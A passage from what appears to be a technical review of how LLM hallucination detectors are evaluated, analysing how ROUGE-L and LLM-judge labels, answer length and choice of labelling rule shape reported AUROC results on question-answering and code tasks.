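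Like ROUGE-L, the judge mostly errs by rejecting right answers, though it errs far less often. It rejected 24 of the 130 right answers and accepted 3 of the 70 wrong ones. Janiak and colleagues don't report the lengths of the rejected answers, but if these tend to be long, the judge's labels retain some of the length bias.

Valjakka and colleagues compared judges' errors with answer length on 900 answers not selected for disagreement. When prompted to look for factual errors, the three judges that agreed best with people disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Disagreement rose with length for all seven judges. This may be partly because long answers are harder for anyone to mark, since the two human annotators also agreed somewhat less on answers cut off at the length limit (a kappa of 0.75)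 than on complete answers (0.83). Judges' labels are therefore least reliable on long answers, where ROUGE-L also fails most.

As another check, Janiak and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with those of the larger GPT-4.1. Kappa was 0.883 on NQ-Open, 0.854 on SQuAD and 0.939 on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was only 0.714, and the researchers dropped that dataset from the study. High agreement shows that the labels are stable, but two models from the same company could share errors.

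### Four other automatic measures

ROUGE-L might be a bad choice among automatic measures, so Janiak and colleagues compared BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval with the judge's labels. SummaC, a tool for checking summaries, uses a model trained on entailment. UniEval is a language model trained to evaluate text, here for factual consistency.

The AUROC values in this table show how well each measure's raw score separates the answers the judge marked right from those it marked wrong, averaged over the three datasets. They have a different meaning from the earlier AUROC values.

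| Measure | Llama, zero-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.921 | 0.878 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.706 | 0.933 | 0.801 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.776 | 0.795 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.848 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.627 |

ROUGE does best in three of the four columns and is a close second in the other. The paper presents these results as evidence that all such measures fall short, but they also show that another automatic measure would usually have produced worse labels. Because these values don't depend on a threshold, they suggest that much of the damage in the zero-shot runs came from the 0.3 cut-off.

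BLEU hardly distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. On the zero-shot answers, its labels have a recall of 0.98 or more, with a precision of 0.539 on Llama and 0.573 on Mistral. The judge marked 54% and 57% of these answers as wrong, respectively, so labelling every answer wrong would have given almost the same precision. BERTScore's labels on Mistral are nearly as indiscriminate, with a recall of 0.990 and a precision of 0.586.

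A much larger comparison, *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025), covered six groups of measures on four datasets, with text from 37 language models. It found that the measures often disagreed with human judgments and that evaluation by GPT-4 gave the best results overall.

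## Answer length as a detector

With a judge's labels, EigenScore and effective rank still separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but a much cheaper method might do as well. Janiak and colleagues tested three length baselines on the same answers:

- Single-answer length is the length of the answer that receives the correctness label.
- Mean length is the average length of the ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0.
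- Length spread is the standard deviation of those ten lengths.

If five of the ten samples have one word and the other five have eleven, mean length is 6 and length spread is 5. Both measures use the same ten samples as semantic entropy and EigenScore, so they are the fair comparison for those detectors. Single-answer length needs only one answer, so it is the fair comparison for perplexity, effective rank and the single-pass log-determinant score, which also use one.

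### Where length wins

The table gives zero-shot AUROC, with the label from ROUGE-L first and the label from the judge second.

| Model | Baseline | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Single-answer length | 0.834 / 0.616 | 0.777 / 0.622 | 0.760 / 0.691 | 0.790 / 0.643 |
| Llama | Mean length | 0.825 / 0.654 | 0.743 / 0.643 | 0.771 / 0.743 | 0.780 / 0.680 |
| Llama | Length spread | 0.711 / 0.644 | 0.664 / 0.627 | 0.759 / 0.754 | 0.711 / 0.675 |
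| Mistral | Single-answer length | 0.934 / 0.634 | 0.860 / 0.624 | 0.929 / 0.673 | 0.908 / 0.644 |
| Mistral | Mean length | 0.890 / 0.643 | 0.828 / 0.626 | 0.875 / 0.667 | 0.864 / 0.645 |
| Mistral | Length spread | 0.516 / 0.512 | 0.540 / 0.505 | 0.613 / 0.572 | 0.556 / 0.530 |

With ROUGE-L labels, single-answer length has the highest mean AUROC of all nine methods on both models. The best result from any of the six detectors is effective rank's 0.925 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where length scores 0.934. With the judge's labels, the mean AUROC of single-answer length falls to about 0.64 on both models, a larger drop than for any of the six detectors.

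With the judge's labels, EigenScore's zero-shot averages are only 0.006 (Llama) and 0.011 (Mistral) higher than those of mean length. Effective rank does slightly worse than single-answer length, although its Mistral average includes a suspiciously low 0.511 on SQuAD. The single-pass log-determinant score does much worse.

The few-shot prompt makes length a better detector under the judge's labels. Each cell of the next table gives Llama's AUROC first and Mistral's second.

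| Method | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer length | 0.686 / 0.664 | 0.687 / 0.685 | 0.640 / 0.729 | 0.671 / 0.693 |
| Mean length | 0.730 / 0.683 | 0.716 / 0.705 | 0.716 / 0.750 | 0.721 / 0.713 |
| Length spread | 0.727 / 0.577 | 0.721 / 0.589 | 0.806 / 0.665 | 0.751 / 0.610 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.730 / 0.734 | 0.741 / 0.698 | 0.849 / 0.765 | 0.773 / 0.732 |
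| EigenScore | 0.744 / 0.686 | 0.733 / 0.691 | 0.762 / 0.706 | 0.746 / 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.714 / 0.698 | 0.681 / 0.690 | 0.638 / 0.703 | 0.678 / 0.697 |
| Log-determinant | 0.690 / 0.663 | 0.636 / 0.631 | 0.618 / 0.630 | 0.648 / 0.641 |

Mean length beats the single-pass log-determinant score in all six comparisons and effective rank in five. It loses to EigenScore on all three datasets with Llama but beats it on two of the three with Mistral. Length spread is slightly ahead of EigenScore on Llama because of one strong result on TriviaQA, but it is the weakest method in the table on Mistral. Single-answer length is the fair comparison for the single-pass score, and it beats that score in five of six cases, once by only 0.001.

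*The Illusion of Progress* claims in its introduction that simple length methods can match or exceed detectors like semantic entropy. Under the judge's labels, there are 36 comparisons between a length baseline and semantic entropy, counting both prompts. Length wins one, by 0.007, ties another, and loses the other 34. The claim fits the internal-state detectors much better than it fits semantic entropy.

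### How closely the detectors follow length

Janiak and colleagues also measured the correlation between each detector's score and answer length. The correlation is 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral for EigenScore, 0.76 and 0.80 for effective rank, and only −0.19 and 0.31 for the single-pass log-determinant score. They interpret the high values as a sign that EigenScore and effective rank may mainly detect variation in length.

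A detector's score can correlate strongly with answer length and still contain other information about correctness. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and length follows the same normal distribution for right and wrong answers. A detector's score is 0.9 times the standardized length plus a second term, which is 0.436 for wrong answers and −0.436 for right ones. The score's correlation with length is 0.9, but its AUROC is 0.75, while length alone has an AUROC of 0.5. Subtracting the length term would leave only the second term, which separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

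We can estimate the AUROC a detector would get from its correlation with answer length alone. If length were the only link between the detector's score and correctness, the score's correlation with being wrong would equal its correlation with length times length's correlation with being wrong. For roughly normal distributions, this product converts into an AUROC. The next table compares this estimate with the few-shot results under the judge, using mean length for the three detectors that sample ten answers and single-answer length for the others. Where the correlation is negative, the estimate assumes that a low score signals an error.

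| Detector | Llama: correlation | Llama: estimate | Llama: measured | Mistral: correlation | Mistral: estimate | Mistral: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.746 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.678 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.697 |
| Log-determinant | −0.19 | 0.53 | 0.648 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.641 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.773 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.732 |
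| Perplexity | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.784 | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.759 | −0.75 | 0.66 | 0.659 |

These estimates are rough because real answer lengths are skewed and the paper doesn't specify the prompt, the datasets or the length measure behind its correlations. Still, the two log-determinant scores seem to fail in different ways. EigenScore does no better on Mistral than its correlation with length would predict, but it does better than predicted on Llama. The single-pass score does better than its weak correlation with length would predict, but still worse than length. It may therefore contain some information that length doesn't, and combining the two could test this.

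A detector's score can also correlate with length because wrong answers are longer and the score tracks errors. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) checked for this with a detector that measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are at the first meaningful token of the answer. They used a judge's labels on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. The detector's confidence fell slightly as answers got longer, with correlations from −0.11 to −0.25 across three models. They removed the linear effect of correctness from both confidence and length. On PopQA, this left correlations of −0.02 to −0.04, so errors explained most of the link. On TriviaQA, correlations of −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral remained.

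Errors can't explain much of EigenScore's correlation with mean length. The AUROCs of the two on Llama imply that each correlates at roughly 0.4 with an answer being wrong. Controlling for correctness would then lower the correlation between them only from 0.83 to (0.83 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 0.80.

The link with length may nevertheless depend on the task. *Generation Space Size* (2025) uses EigenScore to measure how open-ended a task is for a model. It found that EigenScore rose with the length of the model's reasoning on deductive problems, but not on all tasks. Among ten types of easy problem, the type with the shortest reasoning (442 tokens on average) scored −1.09 and the type with the longest (933 tokens) scored −1.10. The paper concludes that the positive correlation doesn't come from how EigenScore is computed.

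### The direction of perplexity

Perplexity rises with answer length on Llama but falls with it on Mistral, so its published AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers under ROUGE-L labels probably comes from a reversed score. Length-normalized entropy may also have been reversed, since its correlation with answer length on Mistral is −0.75 and its published AUROC is 0.718.

*The Illusion of Progress* gives no rule for the direction of each score and no link to code, so readers can't check the directions from the paper alone. Of the 216 AUROC values in its full results, including the length baselines, twelve are between 0.500 and 0.520 and none is below 0.5. Janiak and colleagues therefore probably used the labels to set each direction, either by hand or through their software.

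This would favor the detectors in the comparison with length, because a user has to choose the direction in advance. Single-answer length would not benefit from it here, because longer answers were more often wrong on every dataset.

### The repetition test

Janiak and colleagues also duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no content. AUROC rose on all three datasets.

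| Dataset | Original | 1 repetition | 2 repetitions | 4 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

They name neither the detector nor the labels, but the starting values make it fairly clear that they used zero-shot perplexity with ROUGE-L labels. Among the AUROC values published for Mistral, only that combination has 0.852 on NQ-Open, and it also matches on TriviaQA, at 0.843. The log-determinant score has the same value on TriviaQA but only 0.628 on NQ-Open. The SQuAD value doesn't match, but perplexity's published entry there is probably a mistake.

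The paper also leaves out whether the lengthened answers were relabeled. If they were, the new labels could account for much of the rise. "It was written in 1813" has an F1 of 0.33 against the reference "1813", so it passes the 0.3 threshold. Written twice, it has ten words and still only one match, so its F1 falls to 0.18 and the correct answer fails. With a one-word reference, the longest correct answer that can pass, counted before repetition, drops from five words to two after one repetition and to one after a second repetition. The few answers still marked correct would then be very short, and a score related to length could easily pick them out.

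If the labels stayed the same, the scores must have changed. Repeated text is easy for a model to predict, so duplication lowers perplexity, probably more for a full sentence than for a single name. AUROC would then rise if low perplexity, rather than the usual high perplexity, were treated as the sign of a hallucination.

Either way, AUROC rose by up to 0.11 although no answer became more or less true. The test shows that a result based on ROUGE-L labels can improve for reasons unrelated to truth. It doesn't show how much length affects detectors on answers that a model writes naturally. It also doesn't show whether a judge's labels would prevent the rise, because no published run of the test used a judge. The August 2025 preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* presented the test as a way to isolate the effect of length on evaluation. The final version claims only that superficial changes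 in length can make ROUGE misleading, which the results support better.

### When wrong answers are longer

When a judge labels the answers instead of ROUGE-L, length still detects wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72, so ROUGE-L's errors can't fully explain the link between length and wrong answers. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model follows an instruction to be brief more reliably when it is confident. An earlier study of 14 models, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024), found that concise and verbose answers differed markedly in performance, by 27.61% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset. The study scored answers by recall, which doesn't penalize extra words, so a penalty for length can't explain the difference.

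The wording of a question can also affect answer length. Janiak and colleagues used a language model to make 1,000 TriviaQA questions vaguer. Mistral's accuracy fell from 66.4% to 56.4%, and its median answer length rose from 16 to 28.5 for right answers and from 44 to 62.5 for wrong ones. In a test that mixes clear and vague questions, length could therefore predict errors partly because vague questions lead to both longer answers and more errors.

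In another experiment, they gave the model four instructions about answer length, again with sample answers in the prompt. They probably used TriviaQA, since the accuracy under the first instruction matches Mistral's on that dataset. The paper doesn't give a unit of length, but a median of 16 for such short answers suggests characters. The last column is an estimate of length's AUROC, interpolated from the published quartiles.

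| Instruction | Median, right answers | Median, wrong answers | Accuracy | Length's AUROC, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As briefly as possible | 16 | 46 | 69.7% | 0.7 |
| In a few words | 16 | 43 | 69.8% | 0.7 |
| No instruction about length | 94 | 160 | 63.4% | 0.6 |
| Detailed and comprehensive | 196 | 197 | 60.4% | 0.5 |

The estimate for the first instruction is close to the 0.729 measured for Mistral on TriviaQA. With the last instruction, right and wrong answers no longer differ in length, so length can't separate them. Half of the detailed answers given under that instruction have lengths between about 181 and 213, a range so narrow that an output limit may have cut many of them off.

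Janiak and colleagues conclude from the falling accuracy that length is a contributing cause of hallucination, but in their appendix they write that it is not a direct cause but a consequence of how the model reasons. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the instructions change what the model writes as well as how much, and a longer answer contains more that the judge could mark as wrong.

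They also cite HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark in which hallucinated texts are longer than correct ones for summaries, dialogue and question answering. This is weak support because a language model wrote the hallucinated texts on request, while the correct ones came from existing datasets, so the difference in length may reflect who wrote the text rather than whether it is hallucinated.

### Why the Apple study found no signal in length

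In the study by Santilli and colleagues, answer length ranked last under the judge's labels, and its correlation with correctness was 0.0. Yet both studies used TriviaQA and NQ-Open and included the same version of Mistral-7B.

The instructions to the models are the most likely reason. Santilli and colleagues asked every model for one brief but complete sentence, so a model that knew the answer couldn't just write "Paris". Janiak and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answer, which allows a bare name when the model is sure and an explanation when it isn't. Their experiment with four instructions supports this explanation, since the length signal disappeared when all the answers were about equally long. Asking for one sentence probably makes lengths less uniform than that, so the experiment doesn't prove that such a request would remove the whole signal.

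Two studies of other kinds of text also found that length was a weak detector among answers of similar length. In *HalluCXR* (2026), where models interpret chest X-rays, length alone had an AUROC of 0.782 over all answers but 0.449 on narrow questions with uniformly short answers. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of its answers to 0.85 in the longest. Within each fifth, length was close to chance, with mean AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57.

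Refusals are another possible reason. Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually a sentence, so in the few-shot runs it would be longer than most answers. Their effect would be largest if every refusal was longer than every right answer. Removing the refusals under that assumption gives the lowest AUROC that length could have on the remaining answers.

| Model and dataset, few-shot | Refusals as a share of wrong answers | Single-answer length, AUROC | Lowest possible without refusals |
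|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 27% | 0.686 | 0.57 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 27% | 0.687 | 0.57 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 8% | 0.640 | 0.61 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 5% | 0.664 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 7% | 0.685 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 1% | 0.729 | 0.73 |

Refusals could explain more than half of the margin by which answer length beats chance on two of Llama's datasets, but very little of it on Mistral. Length works best as a detector on Mistral's TriviaQA answers, which include only 11 refusals. The judge in the Apple study probably also marked refusals as wrong, since it checked whether an answer meant the same as the reference. But a refusal isn't unusually long when every answer is a sentence.

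The choice of datasets could explain part of the gap. Santilli and colleagues averaged over four datasets, including SimpleQA, where small models get few answers right, and SQuAD, where they usually get many right when given the passages. Length might have worked as a detector on some datasets and failed on others, and the published averages would not show this. However, Janiak and colleagues found a signal in length on both datasets that the studies share.

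Sampling explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Santilli and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, while Janiak and colleagues sampled the labeled answer at a temperature of 0.1, which gives nearly the same text. Santilli and colleagues didn't include mean length, the better baseline in most of these comparisons, but single-answer length also had an AUROC well above 0.5 in Janiak and colleagues' study.

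The judges also differed. If GPT-4o-mini rejects long correct answers more often than short ones, length will look like a better detector than it is. However, GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed best with GPT-4.1's on TriviaQA, where length did best on Mistral. A direct test would give Mistral both instructions on the same questions, have one judge label all the answers, and report length's AUROC for each instruction.

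## Choosing the label to suit the method, and tasks with exact answers

A researcher who can choose among labelling rules can pick the one that makes a favored detector look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how far this choice can move a detector up the ranking. They also proposed averaging over several LLM judges and tested detectors on tasks where a program checks the answer, so no judge is needed.

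### The most flattering label for each method

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested fourteen methods on question-answering datasets. For the reference ranking, they averaged AUROC over several LLM judges and counted how often each method reached the top three. Then, for each method separately, they picked the labelling rule and settings that most improved its result, and counted again.

Three of the methods in the table are new here. G-NLL is the negative log-probability of the model's most likely answer, summed over its tokens without dividing by length. Minimum token probability uses only the least likely token. SentenceSAR averages the negative log-probability of several sampled answers and lowers the score when the samples resemble each other.

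| Method | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most flattering label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 | 0.319 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 | 0.312 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 | 0.250 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.208 |
| EigenScore | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| SentenceSAR | 0.438 | 0.556 | 0.118 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.562 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
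| Length of sampled answers | 0.250 | 0.312 | 0.062 |

These figures are shares of test runs, not AUROC values. Most are multiples of 1/16, which suggests sixteen runs, each with one model on one dataset. If so, the number of runs with answer length in the top three rises from five to nine, and the number with EigenScore there rises from two to four. Perplexity's 0.444 matches 4/9 rather than a multiple of 1/16, so the number of runs apparently differed between its two columns, and its increase is less exact.

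Some of the increase would appear even if no labelling rule favored any method, because anyone who tries many rules and keeps the best result benefits from chance. The average increase over all fourteen methods is 0.17. EigenScore gains less than that, so the test doesn't show that it is unusually dependent on a convenient label. A method's AUROC can also rise a lot without the method reaching the top three.

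The results in the reference column are more damaging to EigenScore. Even when the judges' verdicts were averaged, answer length ranked in the top three in five runs and EigenScore in only two. This agrees with Janiak and colleagues, who found that length remains a useful detector when a judge labels the answers, but it doesn't fit the Apple study, where length had no value.

In the Apple study, AlignScore agreed with human annotators about as well as a judge did, but here it ranked the methods differently from every other rule. Ielanskyi and colleagues used its smaller model with default settings and suspect that adjustments would improve the agreement.

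The choice of label can do harm even when it is made honestly. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared rules for adjusting the confidence a model states in its own answers. They used the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and a label of 0 or 1, where lower is better. On 141 answers, the rules they had selected with exact-match labels appeared 0.239 better than the model's raw confidence under those labels, but were 0.103 worse under human labels.

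Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. When it wrongly rejects an answer, the rule that gives that answer less confidence scores better. Under the selected rules, a system that accepted only answers with at least 0.8 confidence would have accepted 57.4 fewer right answers per 100, while rejecting only 7.8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the loss was much smaller, at 0.017, and its confidence interval included zero.

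### Averaging over judges

Switching to an LLM judge still leaves some freedom to choose the label, because judges also differ. The same model can mark an answer differently when asked twice, if its output is sampled. Ielanskyi and colleagues used two prompts with judges from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. One asked whether the answer meant the same as the reference answer, and the other treated the reference as an example of a correct answer. The prompt affected the marks substantially, while the sampling temperature had little effect.

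Their remedy has four steps:

1. Compute the detector's scores once and leave them unchanged.
2. Have several judges, which differ in model, prompt or random sampling, mark every answer.
3. Compute a separate AUROC from each judge's marks.
4. Average these AUROCs.

To see how much the choice of a single judge matters, they collected fourteen sets of correctness labels for each dataset and model and computed an AUROC from each set. They then drew some of these values at random with replacement and averaged them, 100 times over. With one judge, the standard deviation was as high as 0.04, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.08 either way. That is far more than EigenScore's average lead over mean length in the zero-shot runs of Janiak and colleagues.

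Averaging four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and adding more than about ten helps little. This follows from how the values were drawn. The average of n independent draws has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so 0.04 becomes 0.02 with four judges and 0.013 with ten, whatever the judges are like. Judging all the experiments cost about $40.

The deviation of 0.04 applies to one detector's AUROC. A lenient or careless judge may raise or lower two detectors' scores together, and their ranking then changes less than either score. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* found that its comparison of detectors stayed stable when a different model judged the answers.

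Averaging the judges' AUROCs is also different from combining their marks. Suppose a detector gives four answers the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4. Judge A marks only the answer with score 4 as wrong, judge B marks those with 3 and 4, and judge C marks those with 1 and 4. The AUROCs are 1, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.83. A majority vote would mark only the answer with score 4 as wrong, giving an AUROC of 1.

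This difference matters because independent errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5, as the Apple study's formula shows, and an average of such values is still too low. Suppose half the answers are right and each of three judges errs independently on 10% of them. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 then scores 0.74 against each judge's labels, so the average is also 0.74. A majority vote errs on 2.8% of the answers and gives 0.78. Averaging AUROCs makes the result steadier, but voting would remove more of the independent errors.

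Disagreement between judges can also reveal bad reference answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the fifteen TriviaQA questions with the most disagreement and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged copy of "wild cat". Another asks for a Canadian-born actor named Sutherland, but the accepted answers include names for a Scottish county.

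### Errors that judges share

Neither averaging nor voting can correct an error that all the judges make. Feng and colleagues raise this objection to the averaging method, and their data suggest that shared errors are the larger problem. They graded 998 answers to questions from NQ and TriviaQA and had people check the facts in 400 of them. The judges gave scores from 0 to 1, and the table shows how much right answers lost and wrong answers received on average.

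| Grader | Lost by right answers | Given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.284 | 0.058 |
| Judge, right or wrong | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| Judge, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 |
| Judge with retrieved facts and a fixed form | 0.082 | 0.073 |

When the right-or-wrong judge graded the same answers twice, its scores differed by 0.018 on average, compared with the 0.198 that right answers lost. Repeated judging reduces only the first number. Many losses occurred because the reference list was incomplete or out of date, and a judge that sees only the list has the same gaps. The human annotators assessed whether answers were factually correct, not whether they matched the list, so the judges look stricter than they would against labels based on the list. On answers that the dataset's own labels mark as correct, the simple judge was more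 accurate than the one with retrieved facts.

Which answers a judge gets wrong can matter more than how many it gets wrong. In one of Feng's tests, a judge's errors led to the wrong choice of confidence rule. When Feng and colleagues shuffled those errors among answers with the same dataset, model and human label, only 8.2% of the shuffles led to the same wrong choice. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found that, across seven judges and seven uncertainty methods, the judges' errors favored some methods and disadvantaged others. The judges' agreement with people didn't fully explain this effect.

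A judge may also rely on its own knowledge instead of the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced references with conflicting ones and found that judges often failed to follow them. The swaps were artificial, but the same tendency could affect ordinary tests if the judge and the tested model share a factual error. The judge would then mark a confident false answer correct, and a detector that gave the answer a low hallucination score would be counted as right.

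*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, by Kulkarni and colleagues, often reports encouraging results for judges, but its evidence is narrow even though it covers 37 language models. Kulkarni and colleagues ran those models on two datasets but had no human labels for their answers. The comparison with existing labels used ready-made answers from two other collections, Begin and HaluEval. The judge, called GPT-4 in the paper, was GPT-4o-mini, which Janiak and colleagues also used.

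The judge's weighted F1 scores on Begin's three human-annotated dialogue sets were 0.84, 0.71 and 0.77. This measure averages the F1 scores of the two classes, weighted by class size, and random marking would get about 0.50 to 0.56. On HaluEval's question-answering set, the judge scored 0.66, while a method that generates questions from an answer and checks them against the source scored 0.87. HaluEval's false answers tend to be longer than its true ones, which may have helped that method.

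### Length bias in the judges

The judge's instructions in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* could penalize correct answers for being longer. For TruthfulQA, the judge chose among five descriptions of an answer. One was that the answer contains everything in the accepted answers plus more, and is fully consistent with them. Kulkarni and colleagues counted this option as a hallucination, so a correct answer could fail because it added a true detail. The same error made ROUGE-L unreliable. The rule makes more sense for the dialogue sets, where an answer is supposed to stay within a given source.

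Without such a rule, judges differ in whether they favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference and positive scores favor the padded answer, a Llama judge scored +0.44 and a Claude judge scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter answer. Both usually recognized when a truncated answer was worse than the complete one. A preference for long answers would make length look worse as a detector of errors, and a preference for short ones would make it look better. But these results may not carry over to checking one answer against a reference, which is a different task from choosing the better of two.

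Studies of single answers give no consistent picture either:

- *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) divided long texts into four groups by length. Judges' accuracy generally fell with length on three of six datasets, but there was no common trend across all six.
- *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) checked a judge on 500 individual facts. It was 92% accurate for short answers and 94% for long ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.
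- *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) found a single judging error in a manual check of 100 outputs. The cause was a longer, paraphrased answer.

None of these studies changes only the length of short factual answers and then has a judge mark them against a reference. Valjakka and colleagues came closest. When they deleted extra material from answers, a strict judge rejected fewer correct ones, but the deletions changed the content as well as the length. A cleaner test would add neutral words to right and wrong answers and count how many marks change.

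### Code and constrained text

Tasks with exact answers avoid labelling errors caused by answer length. In BigCodeBench, a model completes Python functions, and Ielanskyi and colleagues counted a program as right only if it passed every unit test. Unit tests can miss a bug, but a program doesn't fail them for being long. In COLLIE, a model must write text that satisfies constraints, for example on the number of words, and a program checks the result.

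The paper ranks the methods by Elo rating, a system from chess. Each match compares two methods on one model and dataset, and the method with the higher AUROC takes rating points from the other. All methods start at 1000, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one of winning a match. The size of a win has no effect, so a lead of 0.001 in AUROC counts as much as a lead of 0.2. The paper lists only five combinations of model and settings for BigCodeBench and nine for COLLIE, which are few for ranking fourteen methods.

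EigenScore and G-NLL did well on code, where outputs are longer than in question answering. Because unit tests supplied the labels, this is the best evidence so far against attributing EigenScore's performance to bad labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that simple methods were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering. They don't single out any method for COLLIE or discuss how answer length ranked on either task.

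They report that length performed very well in another test without correctness labels. They shuffled some of the words in a passage, asked a question about it, and measured whether each method's score rose with the share of displaced words. Longer answers were a good sign of a damaged passage, so length can indicate that a model is having difficulty even when no label is involved.

COLLIE also shows where judges fail, because a valid text may have nothing in common with the reference. Only the largest judges, using the prompt that treats the reference as an example, produced a ranking of the detectors somewhat like the exact check's. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found a similar limit. When there was one acceptable answer, a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs from 0.645 to 0.919. For summaries, where many answers are acceptable, a reference seemed to make the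 judge mark more correct sentences as wrong, although the increase was close to what chance could produce.

### Whether length explains the results on code

Ielanskyi and colleagues included length as a competing method but reported no results with length held constant. Because their labels are exact, length cannot cause marking errors, but it may still have a real link to failure. A longer program has more room for an error, as does a longer annotated passage in *LLM-Check*, and harder problems may also need longer programs.

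G-NLL would benefit directly from a link between length and failure, because it equals the number of tokens times the average negative log-probability per token. A program of 200 tokens with an average of 0.1 scores 20, while one of 50 tokens with an average of 0.3 scores 15, so the longer program looks more doubtful even though the model was more certain of each token on average. Dividing by length hurt the methods in nearly every setting except the test with shuffled passages. Faulty labels can't explain this on code, so length probably did help to predict failure there.

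EigenScore's case is less clear. On short answers, its score depends heavily on the number of different wordings among the samples. Ten samples of a long program will almost always all differ, so this number can hardly vary between problems. EigenScore may therefore depend more on the content of the samples for code than for trivia, but its score could still vary with length through the embeddings.

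*Code-MUE* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It sampled 100 programs per problem from eight models and tested whether variation in program length could identify problems that the model never solved. Its own method runs the programs and measures how much their outputs differ. The table gives AUROC averaged over the models, but the token-probability column leaves out one model that doesn't provide probabilities.

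| Benchmark | Variation in length | Average token log-probability | Differences in program output |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (completing functions) | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| MBPP (writing short programs) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| QuixBugs (fixing bugs) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| CodeNet (translating programs) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

Variation in length was a poor detector on average, although individual results ranged from 0.32 to 0.83. EigenScore's success on code is therefore unlikely to come from variation in length alone. But the study didn't test EigenScore, or the length of an individual program as a detector, so it doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that long programs fail more often.

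Other results on code give little reason to expect much from any score. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested 17 uncertainty scores computed during generation. The best AUROC for each combination of model and benchmark was between 0.598 and 0.696, and no score ranked well across all combinations.

Problem difficulty can also inflate these figures. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested a probe on hidden states along with several other methods. When the programming language differed between training and testing, AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs written for the same problem. Much of the apparent skill came from recognizing problems that the model tends to fail, and answer length could also help identify those problems. EigenScore gives every program sampled for a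 problem the same score, so it can't distinguish right programs from wrong ones for the same problem.

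## Detectors tested with answer length held constant

A long program or a long passage really does fail more often than a short one, so correct labels don't stop a detector from scoring well by following length. Researchers use four controls to find out what a detector adds:

- They report the AUROC of length alone next to the detector's.
- They regress length out of the score, which means subtracting the part of the score that a straight line in length predicts.
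- They sort the answers into bands of similar length and compute AUROC within each band.
- They match right and wrong answers on length and drop the answers that have no partner.

### Four controls on the same 200 answers

A made-up example shows how much the choice of control matters. In it, 80 of 100 short answers and 20 of 100 long answers are right, and every label is correct. A detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, whether the answers are short or long.

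| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC within each length |
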